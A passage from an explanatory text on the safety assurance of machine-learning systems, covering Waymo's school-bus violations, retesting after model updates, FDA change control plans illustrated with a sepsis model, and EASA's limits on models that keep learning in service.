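That shows violations continued after the fix, but not that the fix achieved nothing. The software had the fault for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year has passed since. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 3. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the real total confidential, and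 quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure, since the first known violation didn't lead to one.

Outsiders also cannot check the comparison with human drivers. The Austin district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, but nobody has published how often Waymo's cars or other cars meet a stopped bus.

### Retesting after an update

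The August update changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users, and the fault appeared in how the cars yielded to buses. Tests of the prediction component alone could have shown an improvement, so after an update the team has to retest the whole system and needs to know which earlier evidence it can still use.

| Evidence | After developers retrain the model |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, failure target and ODD | Still valid if the intended use is the same |
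| Sealed test data and labels | Still valid if nobody used them to design the update and conditions haven't changed |
| Checks of the simulator against track tests | Still valid if the vehicle and sensors are the same |
| Test scores, proofs, coverage results and alert thresholds | The team has to produce them again, because new weights can change the output for any input |
| Trials with staff | The team should repeat at least part, since staff may respond differently to a new pattern of alerts |
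| Miles or patients without a failure | They count for less, because they belong to an earlier version |

Smaller changes need less retesting. If developers change only the alert threshold, they can recalculate sensitivity and false alarms from saved probabilities, though they still have to monitor how staff cope with the new number of alerts.

After retraining a model, the team should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine where they differ. If accuracy on 10,000 cases rises from 95 to 96 percent, the new version may have corrected 300 errors and introduced 200. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal those 200 new errors, and if most of them involve one ward or one kind of vehicle, the update could be more dangerous than the version it replaces. The team can then run the new version alongside the old one on live data without acting on the new version's outputs, review the disagreements,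 and release it in stages.

### Change control plans

US regulators have traditionally evaluated a medical device at one point in time, so a significant change needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get certain changes authorised in advance, then make them without a new submission as long as they follow the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) traces the idea from an FDA proposal in 2019 through a law in 2022 to final guidance for AI-enabled devices in August 2025. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends that a plan describe each change, give the protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks.

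For the hospital with 50 sepsis patients a month, a plan might read:

- **Planned change:** retrain the model once a year on recent records, with the same inputs and the same intended use.
- **Test protocol:** compare the old and new versions on six months of sealed records, which would contain about 300 patients with sepsis.
- **Acceptance limits:** release the new version only if the 95 percent interval for its sensitivity lies entirely above 85 percent and it flags no more than 15 percent of patients.
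- **Rollback:** keep the old version installed, and return to it if confirmed misses reach ten in a month.

Extending the model to children would fall outside this plan and need a new submission.

A limit that compares each version only with the one before it allows a slow decline. Five updates that each lose one point of sensitivity would all pass a two-point limit but leave the model five points below the version the FDA authorised, so the protocol should also compare each update with that version. By the earlier calculation, the rollback rule would take nearly three months on average to respond to a doubled miss rate, so the plan also needs limits on inputs and alert numbers that would trigger sooner. Rolling back helps only if the old version still works, and it may do worse than the faulty new one if the hospital has since changed its laboratory system.

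US rules for monitoring are less settled than those for planned changes. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee that performance.

European aviation guidance is stricter than the FDA's about models that change in service. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper accepts only frozen models, which rules out a collision-avoidance network that continues to learn in flight. The FDA's guidance allows a plan to include updates that software makes automatically, provided they follow the agreed protocol. Freezing the model means that every aircraft flies with the version engineers tested, but even a useful correction needs approval first.

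Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, but this does not in itself mean accepting models that learn in operation. Developers can train a network with reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before approval. EASA has published its responses to comments on the proposal but has not adopted it, so the limit in Issue 02 still applies.
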